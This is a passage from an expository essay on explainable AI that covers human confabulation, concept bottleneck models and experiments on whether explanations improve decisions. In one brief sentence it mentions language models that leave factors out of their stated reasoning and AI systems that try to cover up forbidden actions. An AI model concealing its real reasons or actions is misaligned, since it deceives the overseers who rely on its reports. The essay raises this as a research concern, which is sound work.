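The reasons people gave for the wrong face were as detailed, emotional and confident as those they gave for faces they had really chosen. Some cited features that only the wrong face had. A man who had picked a blonde woman might say dark hair was the reason for his choice, which cannot have been true. Others described the face they had originally picked, for example by praising the woman's smile when the woman in the photograph they now held wasn't smiling. Many answers were too general to fit one face better than the other.

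Johansson told the British Psychological Society's research digest that the interviews afterwards had ruled out the obvious objection that people noticed the swaps and were too polite to say so. Another objection is that choosing between strangers' faces hardly matters to anyone. In a later version with jam and tea, people still noticed no more than a third of the swaps, but these choices don't matter much either.

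*How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2006) presents the method as a continuation of Nisbett and Wilson's work. The experiment shows that people can fluently give reasons for a choice they never made, so a fluent and confident answer is poor evidence that the reasons in it are true. It doesn't show that people's reasons for their real choices are false. Johansson and colleagues say that the experiment doesn't reveal the mechanism. Some people may have forgotten which face they chose and described what they liked about the one in front of them.

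### Working out a person's weights

A loan officer who has decided hundreds of cases has left better evidence than her memory. Researchers can collect her decisions, or ask her to rate invented files, and find the weighted sum that best reproduces them. They do the same with doctors' ratings of patients and judges' rulings. Suppose the officer rates 200 files from 0 to 100, and the best fit, with money in thousands, is

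rating = constant + 1.75 × income − 0.4 × debt + 2 × years in job

These numbers can't be compared directly because the units differ. Multiplying each one by the typical gap between applicants gives its practical influence, which we can compare with what she says:

| Fact | Typical gap | Effect on her rating | Share of the total | Share she reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 8,000 | 14 points | 70% | 40% |
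| Debt | 5,000 | 2 points | 10% | 40% |
| Years in job | 2 years | 4 points | 20% | 20% |

She thinks debt matters as much to her as income, but it has one-seventh of the effect. The invented figures follow a pattern that Slovic and Lichtenstein (1971) described in a review, *Comparison of Bayesian and Regression Approaches to the Study of Information Processing in Judgment*. People tended to rely on a few facts more than they realised and to overstate how much the minor ones counted.

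Dhami (2003), in *Psychological Models of Professional Decision Making*, studied bail decisions in two London courts. A short rule that followed earlier decisions by the police, the prosecution or a previous court predicted the magistrates' decisions better than a model that weighed all the relevant facts, as due process requires. This doesn't prove that the magistrates followed the rule, because the police and prosecutors may have responded to the same facts as the magistrates. Different rules can also fit the same decisions, whether a person or a neural network makes them.

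The fitted weights have other weaknesses. If people with high incomes also have low debts, the weight on income may include some of debt's influence. Researchers therefore like to use invented files in which the facts vary independently. The weights also miss anything outside the file, such as an applicant's face. And the officer may have understood the question differently. She may mean that huge debts would worry her a lot, which could be true even though the debts she actually sees are too similar to affect her ratings much.

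More recent evidence is more favorable to people's self-knowledge. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) reports five studies in which people chose between options with several attributes, then reported how they thought they had chosen. The researchers inferred how each person had really chosen using computer models that allowed for different strategies, not only weighted sums. They conclude that people often knew how they had made their choices and described them more accurately than informed observers did.

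People were more accurate than informed observers, which is a problem for Nisbett and Wilson. They would expect people to be fairly accurate here, because the influences were in plain view and were plausible reasons for choosing. But if people only applied general beliefs about what influences choices, the observers should have done as well. So people do seem to know something about their own decisions that others don't. The loan officer can probably give a fair account of how she used income and debt, but a much worse one of whether the order of the files affected her.

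### Is it a double standard?

It may seem unfair to demand faithful reasons from machines if officials' reasons are often incomplete and sometimes false, as John Zerilli and three colleagues complained in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019). Zerilli later made a related argument in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, that when a machine takes over a human job, we should start by holding it to the standards we set for people in that job. For example, a council that bans tall buildings can explain that it wants to preserve the area's recreational facilities and believes the ban will protect them. We don't inspect the councillors' brains, and scans of them would be much less useful than this explanation, though more detailed.

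Zerilli thinks such an explanation is often enough if it is brief and lets us predict what the decision-maker will do in other cases. He follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who recommends treating a chess program as if it wanted to win because this is the easiest way to predict its moves. Neither the comparison nor Zerilli's argument requires machines to literally have beliefs. We could likewise treat a parole system as if it believed that people with many earlier offences are likely to reoffend and wanted to give accurate risk scores. If the system also "believed" that Hispanic people with a sibling convicted over a union picket are dangerous, knowing this would be enough for a prisoner to challenge it.

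Zerilli asks that these explanations predict a machine's decisions at least as well as officials' reasons predict theirs. He accepts that we sometimes need to look deeper, for instance when a system malfunctions or relies on a correlation that nobody understands.

Zerilli's argument is weakest where it relies on prediction. He discusses an explanation that cites race even though the system doesn't use it, which is the problem Rudin saw in ProPublica's imitation of COMPAS. He grants that such an explanation would be somewhat misleading but still thinks it valuable if it predicts the scores. A defendant who went to court over it would be claiming that the system used race, when it never received that information.

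He also assumes that machines have no hidden motives. That is reasonable for the networks he was writing about, which were trained to make a single kind of prediction, such as a risk score. The assumption is much less safe for a language model, which may leave the branch manager's note out of its stated reasoning, or for the AI systems whose attempts to cover up forbidden actions Anthropic's researchers now investigate.

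*Algorithmic and Human Decision Making* (Günther and Kasirzadeh, 2022) defends the double standard. It describes two kinds of situation in which we should require more transparency from algorithms than from people, and applies the argument to cases such as automated transport. The conclusion is plausible because we can usually guess how another person will misread a road or a loan file, since we make similar mistakes. We have much less idea how a network will go wrong, so a short account of its "beliefs" is less reassuring than the same account from a person.

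Another reply is that an official's stated reason can shape her later decisions, even if it was a poor account of the first one. If a loan officer writes that she refused someone for owing half a year's income, the applicant can ask why that matters. The next applicant who owes as much can expect the same treatment, and the officer has to explain the difference if she approves him. Courts turn this into precedent. A manager can also discipline or dismiss the officer if her reasons don't stand up. When a separate program writes a reason for a network's decision, that reason doesn't change how the network makes later decisions.

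This shows what we lose when a machine merely produces official-sounding reasons, but a lender could make up for some of that loss. It could turn the stated reason into a rule and check that the network follows it in 10,000 other files, which is a stricter test of consistency than any officer faces. It could also name an employee who answers for the refusals. Asking more of the network seems fair, because the lender can rerun it with one fact changed. Nobody can do that with an officer, which is partly why we accept less from people.

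### Which human judgement should a system match?

Suppose the lender wants its system to judge as its officer does. The lender could fit the system to her past ratings or build it from the weights she reports. Consider an applicant whose income is 8,000 above average (one typical gap) and whose debts are 10,000 above average (two typical gaps). Under the weights fitted to her ratings, he scores 14 − 4 = 10 points above the average applicant. Her reported weights divide the same 20 points differently, with 8 points each for income and debt per typical gap, so he scores 8 − 16 = −8, or 8 points below average. Both systems match her judgement in some sense, but they disagree about whether he is a good risk.

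Records of who repaid would show which set of weights predicts better, as in Meehl's comparisons of clinicians and formulas. The lender could also show the officer the table. She might decide she has been neglecting debt and change how she rates files, or admit that debt matters less to her than she thought. Either way, she would be treating her stated reasons as a standard for her decisions, which they can be even if they don't describe how she has been deciding.

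A language model trained on her refusal letters would learn to cite debt as the reason about as often as she does, and applicants would probably find its letters convincing. If the model decided mostly on income, its explanations would be wrong in the same way as hers.

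## What if a decision turns on something people have no concept for?

The loan officer's letters may misstate her reasons, but the applicant at least knows what debt is and why it might worry a lender. A system that has searched a million files for patterns could refuse the applicant because of something nobody thinks of as a reason or has a word for.

Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, separate two problems that people tend to confuse. A model is inscrutable when its rules are too complex, numerous and entangled for anyone to follow. It is nonintuitive when people can follow its rules but can't see why they make sense. The second problem also occurs in mathematics. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow remembers spending many hours as a student checking every step of a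 proof, then having no answer when his adviser asked for the intuition behind it.

Suppose the invented lender subtracts two points from the score of anyone whose phone battery was below 20 percent when they applied. Someone with an income of 30,000, debts of 5,000 and one year in her job would then score 4 instead of 6 if her battery was low. She can check the arithmetic, and she knows what would have changed the decision. She will still want to know what her battery has to do with repaying a loan, and the lender may have no answer except that people with low batteries defaulted more often in its records.

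Making the rule readable therefore solves only one of the two problems. Selbst and Barocas say that an inscrutable model needs a sensible description of its rules, while a nonintuitive one needs a satisfying account of why the rules are what they are. They also point out that people usually judge whether a rule is acceptable by intuition, without admitting it. Intuition works well enough for debt, and it worked for the pneumonia rule about asthma. But organisations use machine learning partly because it finds patterns people wouldn't expect. They lose that benefit if they reject every odd rule, but accepting every odd rule that predicts well could mean sending pneumonia patients with asthma home.

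Selbst and Barocas therefore want people to explain how they developed a model, as well as what its rules are. The lender's records might show, for example, that nearly all the flat batteries came from one late-night advertising campaign, so the rule probably reflects the campaign. This seems a good way to catch bad rules, but it helps less when a pattern holds up, because the lender still has to argue that a flat battery is a fair reason to refuse someone.

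### Making a network use concepts people have

Everyone at least knows what a phone battery is. In a network that reads photographs, the ingredients of the decision may have no names at all. One remedy is to make the network use a list of named concepts, as Koh and colleagues did in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). A network might look at a photograph of a mole and estimate, for each concept on the list, how likely it is to be present. A separate model then predicts melanoma from those estimates alone. Much as in *Measuring What Matters* (2026), which uses this example, we can write the two steps as

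cₖ = gₖ(x), for each concept k from 1 to m

prediction = h(c₁, …, cₘ)

where x is the photograph, gₖ is the detector for concept k, and h is the final model, which is often a simple weighted sum. An invented h might be

risk = 3 × streaks + 2 × irregular border + 1 × several colours

with a biopsy for anyone who reaches 4. If the detectors give 0.2 for streaks, 0.9 for the border and 0.8 for colours, the risk is 0.6 + 1.8 + 0.8 = 3.2, so there is no biopsy. A dermatologist who can see streaks in the photograph changes 0.2 to 1. The risk becomes 5.6 and the patient gets a biopsy.

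If the final model also had access to the photograph, she couldn't correct the decision as reliably, because the photograph could still influence the prediction whatever she typed in. Language models have the same problem when they answer from the question as well as their written reasoning. She can also test a detector by editing the photograph, for instance by painting out the streaks to see whether the score falls.

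However, the final model can't use anything that isn't on the list. Suppose 100 moles have identical concept values and 70 of them are melanomas. The final model must give all 100 the same answer, so it can't get more than 70 right, even if a subtle texture in the photographs would separate them perfectly. Koh and colleagues nevertheless found their models comparable in accuracy to ordinary networks. In March 2026, MIT News described a newer method that improves the accuracy of such models and gives shorter, clearer explanations. So the loss of accuracy can be small when experts already know what to look for, and should be largest where a network has found something useful that they have no name for.

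Someone also has to label the concepts in the training pictures. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes versions that avoid this work. In one, a language model proposes the concepts, and a network trained to match pictures with text scores how well each picture fits each concept. But "streaks" then means whatever that network associates with the word.

### When a concept score carries something else

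A streaks score such as 0.8 can hold information about more than streaks. Suppose dermatologists often lay a ruler beside a mole that worries them. If the detectors and the final model are trained together, the streaks detector may learn to give 0.8 instead of 0.6 when the picture includes a ruler. Both scores still mean "probably streaks", so the detector looks accurate, but the ruler has added 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 to the risk, and the explanation on the screen lists that increase as due to streaks.

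Researchers call this leakage. It makes the explanation unfaithful and corrections unreliable. If the dermatologist replaces the score with 1, she unknowingly removes the information about the ruler, so the prediction may change by more or less than it should.

Researchers have proposed training the detectors separately from the final model, so that training doesn't reward the detectors for passing on extra information. They can also round each score to yes (1) or no (0). Rounding turns both 0.6 and 0.8 into 1, which removes the ruler's influence. It also removes legitimate uncertainty, because the final model treats a score of 0.51 the same as one of 0.99.

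*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) objects to the design itself, because training ensures that we can read a concept from its score, but not that the score contains nothing else. Margeloiu (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, tested what the detectors responded to and found that the learned concepts didn't correspond to anything meaningful in the pictures. One possible reason is that if every bird of a species has the same wing colour, a network can get "wing colour" right by recognising the beak. It would then be wrong about a bird with an unusual wing colour, and its explanation would mention the wing, which it hadn't used.

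### A car that stops for cyclists

In September 2026, researchers from MIT and the self-driving car company Motional published a system of this kind in *Nature*. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* explains how it works. The researchers put a module called CW-Net in the middle of the network that plans the car's route. The module converts the network's activations into concepts such as "close to cyclist" or "approaching stopped vehicle", and the last part of the planner has to use those concepts to choose what the car does. They trained the module to imitate the original planner's decisions so that the car would drive as well as before.

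In a test of CW-Net on a private track with a safety driver on board, the car always stopped when it came near a cyclist. The driver assumed that the car had detected the cyclist, but CW-Net's output showed that it hadn't. The planner wasn't properly configured to detect the cyclist and had chosen a path that would have hit him. The car stopped only because a separate emergency brake cut in at close range. A driver who knows this can slow down or take over earlier, and an engineer can fix the planner.

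The explanation here was plausible but false, and a person would have had no reason to doubt it. The example also shows why it helps to display concepts that are absent. Eoin Kenny, who led the work, says the explanations come with certain guarantees because the concepts help to cause the decision. But those guarantees are only as reliable as the concept scores. If the score for "close to cyclist" also carries information about something else, the display will be misleading in the same way as the streaks score.

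The method also needs a lot of data. The researchers used 130 million example scenes, each labelled with several concepts. Even so, the car's display can show only concepts that somebody put on the list. If the car brakes for a sofa in the road and the list has nothing like that, the display will show a related concept at best.

### What judges see in a mugshot

Researchers can also let a network use whatever patterns it finds, then ask people to name them. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, did this with judges' decisions about whom to jail before trial in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina. They trained a network to predict those decisions using only the pixels of each defendant's mugshot.

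The mugshot alone accounted for up to half of the predictable variation in decisions, though no model could predict every decision, even from the whole case file. An earlier version of the paper, *Algorithmic Behavioral Science*, reports that the photographs remained highly predictive after the researchers controlled for race, skin colour, other demographic facts and the facial features that psychologists had already studied. When people guessed who would be jailed from the same photographs, they did significantly worse than the network. So the network apparently detected something that people overlook.

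Any two real defendants' faces differ in so many ways that comparing them wouldn't reveal what affected the predicted chance of jail. Ludwig and Mullainathan therefore used a program that generates realistic faces. They worked out which changes to a face would raise or lower the prediction, and had the program produce altered versions. They then showed people artificial faces that differed mainly in whatever moved the prediction, and asked them to describe the difference. According to Bocconi University, more than 30 percent of the participants said that one face was "well-groomed". The researchers also found a second feature, "heavy-faced". Both features were correlated with the judges' real decisions, even after accounting for the factors that researchers already knew about.

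The altered faces are good evidence about the network but weaker evidence about judges. An unkempt defendant may also be poor, ill or homeless, and the judge may have responded to that instead. To find out, someone would have to give judges files that differ only in how well groomed the defendant looks. Ludwig and Mullainathan rightly present the two features as hypotheses. The network may also have found other features that no one has named. The figure of up to half applies to the whole photograph, not just to these two features.

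People already had the concept "well-groomed" but had missed its connection with jail, so in Selbst and Barocas's terms the pattern was nonintuitive once somebody had described it. Having a name for the pattern makes a great difference to a defendant. Before anyone had found it, his lawyer could only have complained that pixels predicted the judge's decision. Now the lawyer can ask whether the judge would have jailed a tidier man, and no court would defend untidy hair as a reason for detention.

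### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Chess is a better test of whether people can learn a concept they don't already have. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned the game only by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person. It combines a network, which suggests moves and evaluates positions, with a search through possible continuations. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to extract concepts from AlphaZero that human players lack.

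They define a concept as a unit of knowledge that one player can teach another and that helps with a task. They assume that a weighted sum of the network's activations can measure how strongly a concept is present. To find the weights, they take the continuation AlphaZero chose and a worse one that it considered and rejected. If z⁺ stands for the activations along the chosen continuation and z⁻ for those along the rejected one, the weights v should satisfy

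v · z⁺ > v · z⁻

at every step, while using as few of the activations as possible. The idea is that AlphaZero preferred the chosen continuation because it contained more of something. When the point of a plan is to avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed.

Schut and colleagues first checked the method on concepts that already have names. In new positions, the inequality held 99 percent of the time for concepts that describe which pieces are on the board, 92 percent for a set of strategic themes, and 76 percent for concepts taken from Stockfish, another chess program. Strengthening a concept in the activations also made AlphaZero's moves fit that concept better, so the network was using what the weights measured.

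To look for advanced ideas, they used only positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. They then filtered the results:

- **Teachability.** An earlier version of AlphaZero, which rarely found the right moves for a concept, studied examples of it. Schut and colleagues looked for improvement on new examples, and compared it with the effect of studying random positions. This stage removed 97.6 percent of the candidates.
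- **Novelty.** They collected activations from 17,184 positions in AlphaZero's games and as many from human games, then tried to rebuild each concept from either set. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the more accurate reconstruction. This removed 27.1 percent of what was left.

Of every 1,000 candidate concepts, about 24 would pass the teachability test, and 17 or 18 of those would also pass the novelty test. A concept counts as novel if it fits AlphaZero's games better than human games, as AlphaZero's network represents them, so some player may still have thought of it.

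Four of the world's top grandmasters then tried to learn the surviving concepts. They solved positions, studied examples of AlphaZero's moves, and tried to solve new positions. In one example, most players would capture a pawn or piece with the rook on the side of the board where they were already attacking, but AlphaZero moves its queen back to regroup on the other side. All four grandmasters agreed with AlphaZero more often after studying the examples, and their comments suggested that they understood its plans.

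All four players improved, which is encouraging but not strong evidence. If the examples had been useless and each player had been equally likely to do better or worse, all four would still have improved one time in 16 (½ × ½ × ½ × ½). Four players are also too few for a useful comparison group, like the student networks that studied random positions. The players may have learned specific concepts, or only that AlphaZero's answer is often a quiet move when a capture looks natural.

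The study removed nearly all the candidate concepts because another network couldn't readily learn them, so it can't show that most of AlphaZero's knowledge is teachable. It also provides little evidence about people who aren't among the best in the world at the task. Chess players have a reason to imitate AlphaZero, because it wins. But if a lender taught its loan officers to agree with its system in the same way, they would have to wait years to learn from defaults whether they had picked up an insight or a mistake.

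### Inventing the missing words

The grandmasters learned from examples and didn't need names for what they had learned. A refused applicant can't be expected to study hundreds of files, so she needs a shorter explanation. John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim, who worked on the AlphaZero study, have proposed that people coin new words. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) argues that people and machines have different concepts, so existing words will often fail to describe what a machine is doing. A new word could name a machine's concept for people, or a human concept for the machine. It should be general enough to reuse and precise enough to be informative.

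In one experiment, researchers added new words to a language model's vocabulary and trained only the numbers that represent those words. One new word let them control the length of the model's answers, and another made the answers more varied.

These tests show that people can use an invented word to steer a model, but not that they can use one to understand it, since people already have words for length and variety. The applicant needs a word that explains the model's decision to her. If the lender tells her that it refused her for "high blick", she has learned nothing. The lender would have to show her files with a lot of blick and files with little, until she could judge how much a new file had. It would also have to change the amount in her own file and confirm that the decision changed. Even if she then understood the word, she might still ask why anyone should be refused a loan for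 it.

We may not need many new words, either. People found "well-groomed" in their existing vocabulary, and Schut and colleagues report that AlphaZero's concepts often combine familiar chess ideas in unfamiliar ways. A sentence can describe such a combination, and people can add a word later as shorthand. New words would be more valuable for patterns that people can learn to recognise but can't describe, though nobody knows how common those are. Tools that translate activations into ordinary English get many details wrong, but that may be because the tools are flawed, not because English is inadequate.

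### A proof before the understanding

Some justifications are secure before many people understand them. In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the time needed to solve a logic problem called 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables. The model behind Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) found the core algorithm with no human input, and the paper appeared with the label "Human understanding: some parts". But both results had been formalised in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so people mainly had to check that the Lean statement meant what they thought it did. Szeider confirmed this for OpenAI's version in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*. In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), Fortnow accepted the result without verifying the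 proof himself, and pointed readers to simpler proofs that Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had already posted. A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published an elementary 18-page proof, as Cook reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026). The simpler proofs made the result easier to understand, but it was already justified. A lender can't defend refusing a loan in this way, because nobody has written down exactly what a computer would have to prove to show that the refusal was right.

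## Do explanations help people judge AI decisions?

Since nobody can prove that a refusal was right, people have to judge it for themselves. Suppose a loan officer sees the system's recommendation on each file before she makes the final decision, and the lender is considering whether to show her the system's reasons as well. It might hope that the reasons will help her:

- predict what the system will recommend;
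- notice when it is wrong;
- make better decisions than she would with the recommendation alone;
- trust the system or find it fair.

Researchers often test whether an explanation serves one purpose and draw conclusions about another. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) lists five purposes of explanations, including getting people to accept a system and revealing its faulty reasoning. These two can conflict, because someone who has accepted a system has less reason to look for its mistakes.

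### Why agreement is a poor measure

The easiest thing to count is how often the officer follows the recommendation. Suppose the system is right about 80 files in 100. She can only approve or refuse, so whenever she overrules a wrong recommendation she gets the right answer. Some invented figures show what explanations might do:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the system when it is right (80 files) | 60 | 76 |
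| Follows the system when it is wrong (20 files) | 10 | 18 |
| Correct decisions | 70 | 78 |

With explanations, she follows the system 94 times instead of 70 and gets eight more files right. But she catches only 2 of its 20 mistakes instead of 10, and she would do better by accepting every recommendation. If the system were right only half the time, and she still followed its correct and incorrect recommendations at the same rates, explanations would lower her accuracy from 62.5 to 52.5 percent.

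Researchers usually define over-reliance as following a system when it is wrong. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) objects that this definition judges people partly by luck. Suppose a loan officer reviews two applicants with identical files. She follows the system's recommendation to approve both, and one repays while the other defaults. By the usual definition, she over-relied on the system in the second case, although she couldn't have told the applicants apart. Fok and Weld would ask instead whether the system was more likely than she was to be right about such files. That is fairer to her but harder to measure, because researchers need to know how accurate the officer and the system each are on each kind of file.

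### Predicting what a system will do

Bin Rawshan and colleagues used forward simulation to compare trees with weights. This method avoids the problem of agreement because people have to predict the system's answer without seeing it, so they can't copy it.

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used it to measure how much worse people do when an explanation is partly wrong. They showed 200 people wiggly curves that an AI had supposedly sorted into two classes. Each curve had a peak (class A) or a valley (class B) added at a random place, but the rest of the curve had peaks and valleys of similar size, so people could hardly spot the added one by eye. Coloured highlighting showed them where to look, but they still had to work out that a peak there meant one class and a valley the other.

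There was no real AI. Baer and colleagues had made up the rule, so they knew exactly what a correct explanation would highlight. For three of the four groups they shifted the highlighting so that it only partly covered the right place. Everyone had 20 practice curves with feedback, then 20 test curves without it:

| Overlap with the right place | Correct predictions | People who could name the rule |
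|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would have given a score of 50 percent, so people learned very little from explanations that were 70 percent correct. The drop in scores between 100 and 85 percent overlap might be due to chance. Scores did not differ meaningfully between 70 and 55 percent, so improving an explanation method from 55 to 70 percent on this measure would have helped hardly anyone.

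Even fully correct explanations helped only some people. Of the 51 who had them, 23 correctly predicted the AI's decision on at least 16 of the 20 test curves, while many of the others did little better than guess. When Baer and colleagues asked those 23 what pattern the AI used, 12 named the right one, 9 named a wrong one and 2 named none. Some of them may have learned the pattern but been unable to describe it, since abstract curves are hard to put into words. A loan officer who predicts a system well might still explain its rule incorrectly to an applicant.

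People's sense of their own understanding was also unreliable. In the group with fully correct explanations, 59 percent agreed that they understood how the AI worked. In the group with the worst explanations, 37 percent agreed, even though that group performed close to chance.

Baer and colleagues had no group without explanations, so they can't tell whether badly placed highlighting misled people or just didn't help them. Predicting a system's decisions is also only part of judging it, because an officer could foresee every refusal without knowing which were mistakes.

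### Deciding with a system's help

Experiments have mostly not found that explanations improve people's decisions. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) asked people to predict apartment prices with a model's help, and Fok and Weld count this study among those in which explanations didn't improve performance. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal and colleagues tested explanations written by experts and explanations that presented the two most likely answers whenever the AI was unsure. In some tasks, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone, but they did about as well when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

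Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a bad model. According to MDedge, 226 clinicians saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without, for nine descriptions of hospital patients who might have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that a standard model with explanations raised the clinicians' accuracy by 4.4 percentage points. Deliberately biased models lowered it by 11.3 points, and explanations didn't reduce the harm. Yet the explanations made the bias visible. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that they highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

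The largest summary of such work is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis that pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences in standard deviations to compare tasks with different scoring. People with AI help did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Neither explanations nor showing the AI's confidence made a significant difference.

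An average effect near zero doesn't prove that explanations never matter. Results varied widely between experiments, and the average can include some explanations that helped and others that did harm. The results did depend on whether people were already better than the AI. In one experiment, people identified birds correctly 81 percent of the time and the AI 73 percent, and together they reached 90 percent. When the same researchers asked people to spot fake hotel reviews, people alone got 55 percent right, the AI 73 percent and the two together only 69 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI.

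Two later studies found no clear benefit from adding explanations to an AI's output. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. They were right 82.5 percent of the time alone, 87.7 percent with an AI's prediction, and 88.5 percent when they also saw which parts of the scan had influenced it. The last gain was not statistically significant. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* reports on evaluators who screened real entries to a competition for social projects. The AI's recommendations alone improved their decisions. Adding written reasons made them follow the AI more but did not make their decisions any better.

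Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, found the same pattern as in the invented figures for the loan officer. In their study, 257 medical students made 3,855 diagnoses with an AI that was right 73 percent of the time. Explanations raised the students' accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, so the benefit of explaining depended on how accurate the AI was.

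People may also not read explanations. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, asked people to predict which university students would drop out. As a test of attention, one explanation contained a hidden instruction to choose the wrong answer, and 87 percent of participants missed it. In 44.8 percent of cases, people spent less than five seconds on the AI's advice. They weren't necessarily being careless, because the hidden instruction was in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with everybody's initial choice, and people spent much longer on the advice when the AI disagreed with them. But an officer who reads explanations only when she disagrees with the system won't notice cases where both are wrong.

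### The persuasion paradox and its revision

In April 2026 an experiment seemed to show that well-written explanations hide errors. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Persuasion Paradox*, gave 100 students puzzles in which they had to find the missing panel in a grid of shapes. Each student had ten puzzles, and in the groups with AI help the AI was right about six of them. One group of 20 saw a written explanation with the AI's answer. Another group of 20 saw the probability it gave to each possible answer. A later experiment with 80 people used verbal reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test:

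| Task and form of help | Followed the AI when it was right | Found the right answer when it was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes, written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Shapes, probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| LSAT, written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| LSAT, probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

On the shape puzzles, people shown probabilities caught more than twice as many errors as people shown explanations. Cohen and colleagues concluded that fluent explanations make people trust an AI more without making them more accurate. They also drew on a smaller study in which 27 students answered similar puzzles, saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation. Seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37.0 to 49.8 percent. After the explanation, their accuracy was 48.8 percent, but they were more confident.

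In August Cohen and colleagues revised the paper, gave it a new title and dropped the claim about persuasion. The percentages were the same, but the differences between groups in catching errors were no longer statistically significant (p = 0.055). If the form of help made no difference, gaps at least this large would turn up about 5.5 percent of the time, just over the usual 5 percent limit. The April version had reported the differences as highly significant, but it gave the same test result for catching errors as for overall accuracy, probably by mistake.

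Each group had 20 people, and each person saw four wrong AI answers, giving each group 80 chances to catch an error. The group shown explanations caught 13 errors, and the group shown probabilities caught 30. This large gap may well be real, but a few unusually careful students could have produced much of it. The explanations and the probabilities also came from different AI models, whose mistakes may not have been equally easy to spot.

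The LSAT results also fit poorly with a general persuasion effect, because the written explanations did best on every measure. They even beat explanations by human experts, with which people got 55.5 percent right. However, in *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues gave similar questions to 559 people and found that those who saw a summary of the AI's reasoning did no better than those who saw only its answer. The two studies don't contradict each other, because a summary of a model's reasoning differs from an explanation written for a reader. But the larger study gives a lender little reason to expect the 24-point gain that Cohen and colleagues found over showing the AI's answer alone.

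### When might an explanation help?

Fok and Weld think that explanations improve decisions only when they make an answer cheaper to check. Suppose an AI says that a maze has a way out. Without an explanation, you have to solve the maze yourself or take the AI's word for it. If the AI draws the path, you can follow it with a finger and see whether it crosses a wall. This works even with a poor AI. In one of their examples, the AI is right only 10 percent of the time, but people can always tell when. Somebody who is right 80 percent of the time alone would then reach

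0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82

because she accepts the AI's answer in the tenth of cases where it is right and solves the rest herself.

Explanations of the same form can differ in whether they let the reader check the AI's answer. If an AI says that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights that sentence in a trusted encyclopedia, the reader can confirm the answer from that sentence alone. If it calls a film review positive and highlights "the special effects wowed me", the reader still has to finish the review, which may end by calling the film terrible. Both highlights could be faithful, meaning that they show what the AI used. Fok and Weld therefore think that when someone is making a single decision, faithfulness matters much less than whether the explanation lets them check the answer.

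Fok and Weld compared 29 combinations of study and task. In the five where they judged that the explanation let people check the AI's answer, people and AI together did better than either alone. In 21 of the others, people and AI together did not do better. In the remaining three they did, but it was unclear whether the explanations had contributed. This pattern is impressive, but Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed checking.

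This account gives little reason to expect explanations to help with loan decisions. No explanation lets a loan officer check whether an applicant will repay, because the loan hasn't come due yet. She can only check parts of the case, such as whether the 15,000 of debt in the file matches a bank statement.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, start from the information a person has. They imagine an ideal reasoner who knows how every combination of facts relates to the outcome and always makes the best choice on the evidence. If R is the average result of her decisions, then

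R(file, prediction, explanation) = R(file, prediction)

The program computes the explanation from the file and the prediction, so the explanation can't contain any information about the outcome that isn't already in those two. If the file includes everything the model used, the prediction adds no information to the file either. An explanation can therefore help only someone who lacks part of the file or who, like any real officer, can't work out everything that follows from it.

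Guo and colleagues pose three questions for anyone who plans to use explanations. How much could decisions improve if people made the best possible use of the case file? How much of that improvement do people already achieve? How much better do they actually decide when they get the explanation? Their example, deciding whether to do a biopsy, used hospital records and chest X-rays. Perfect use of this information would improve the average result by about a quarter over ignoring it, so there was room for explanations to help. But explanations using LIME, SHAP or similar past cases each carried only a small part of the information on their own, so a doctor would still have to get most of it from the X-ray and the records.

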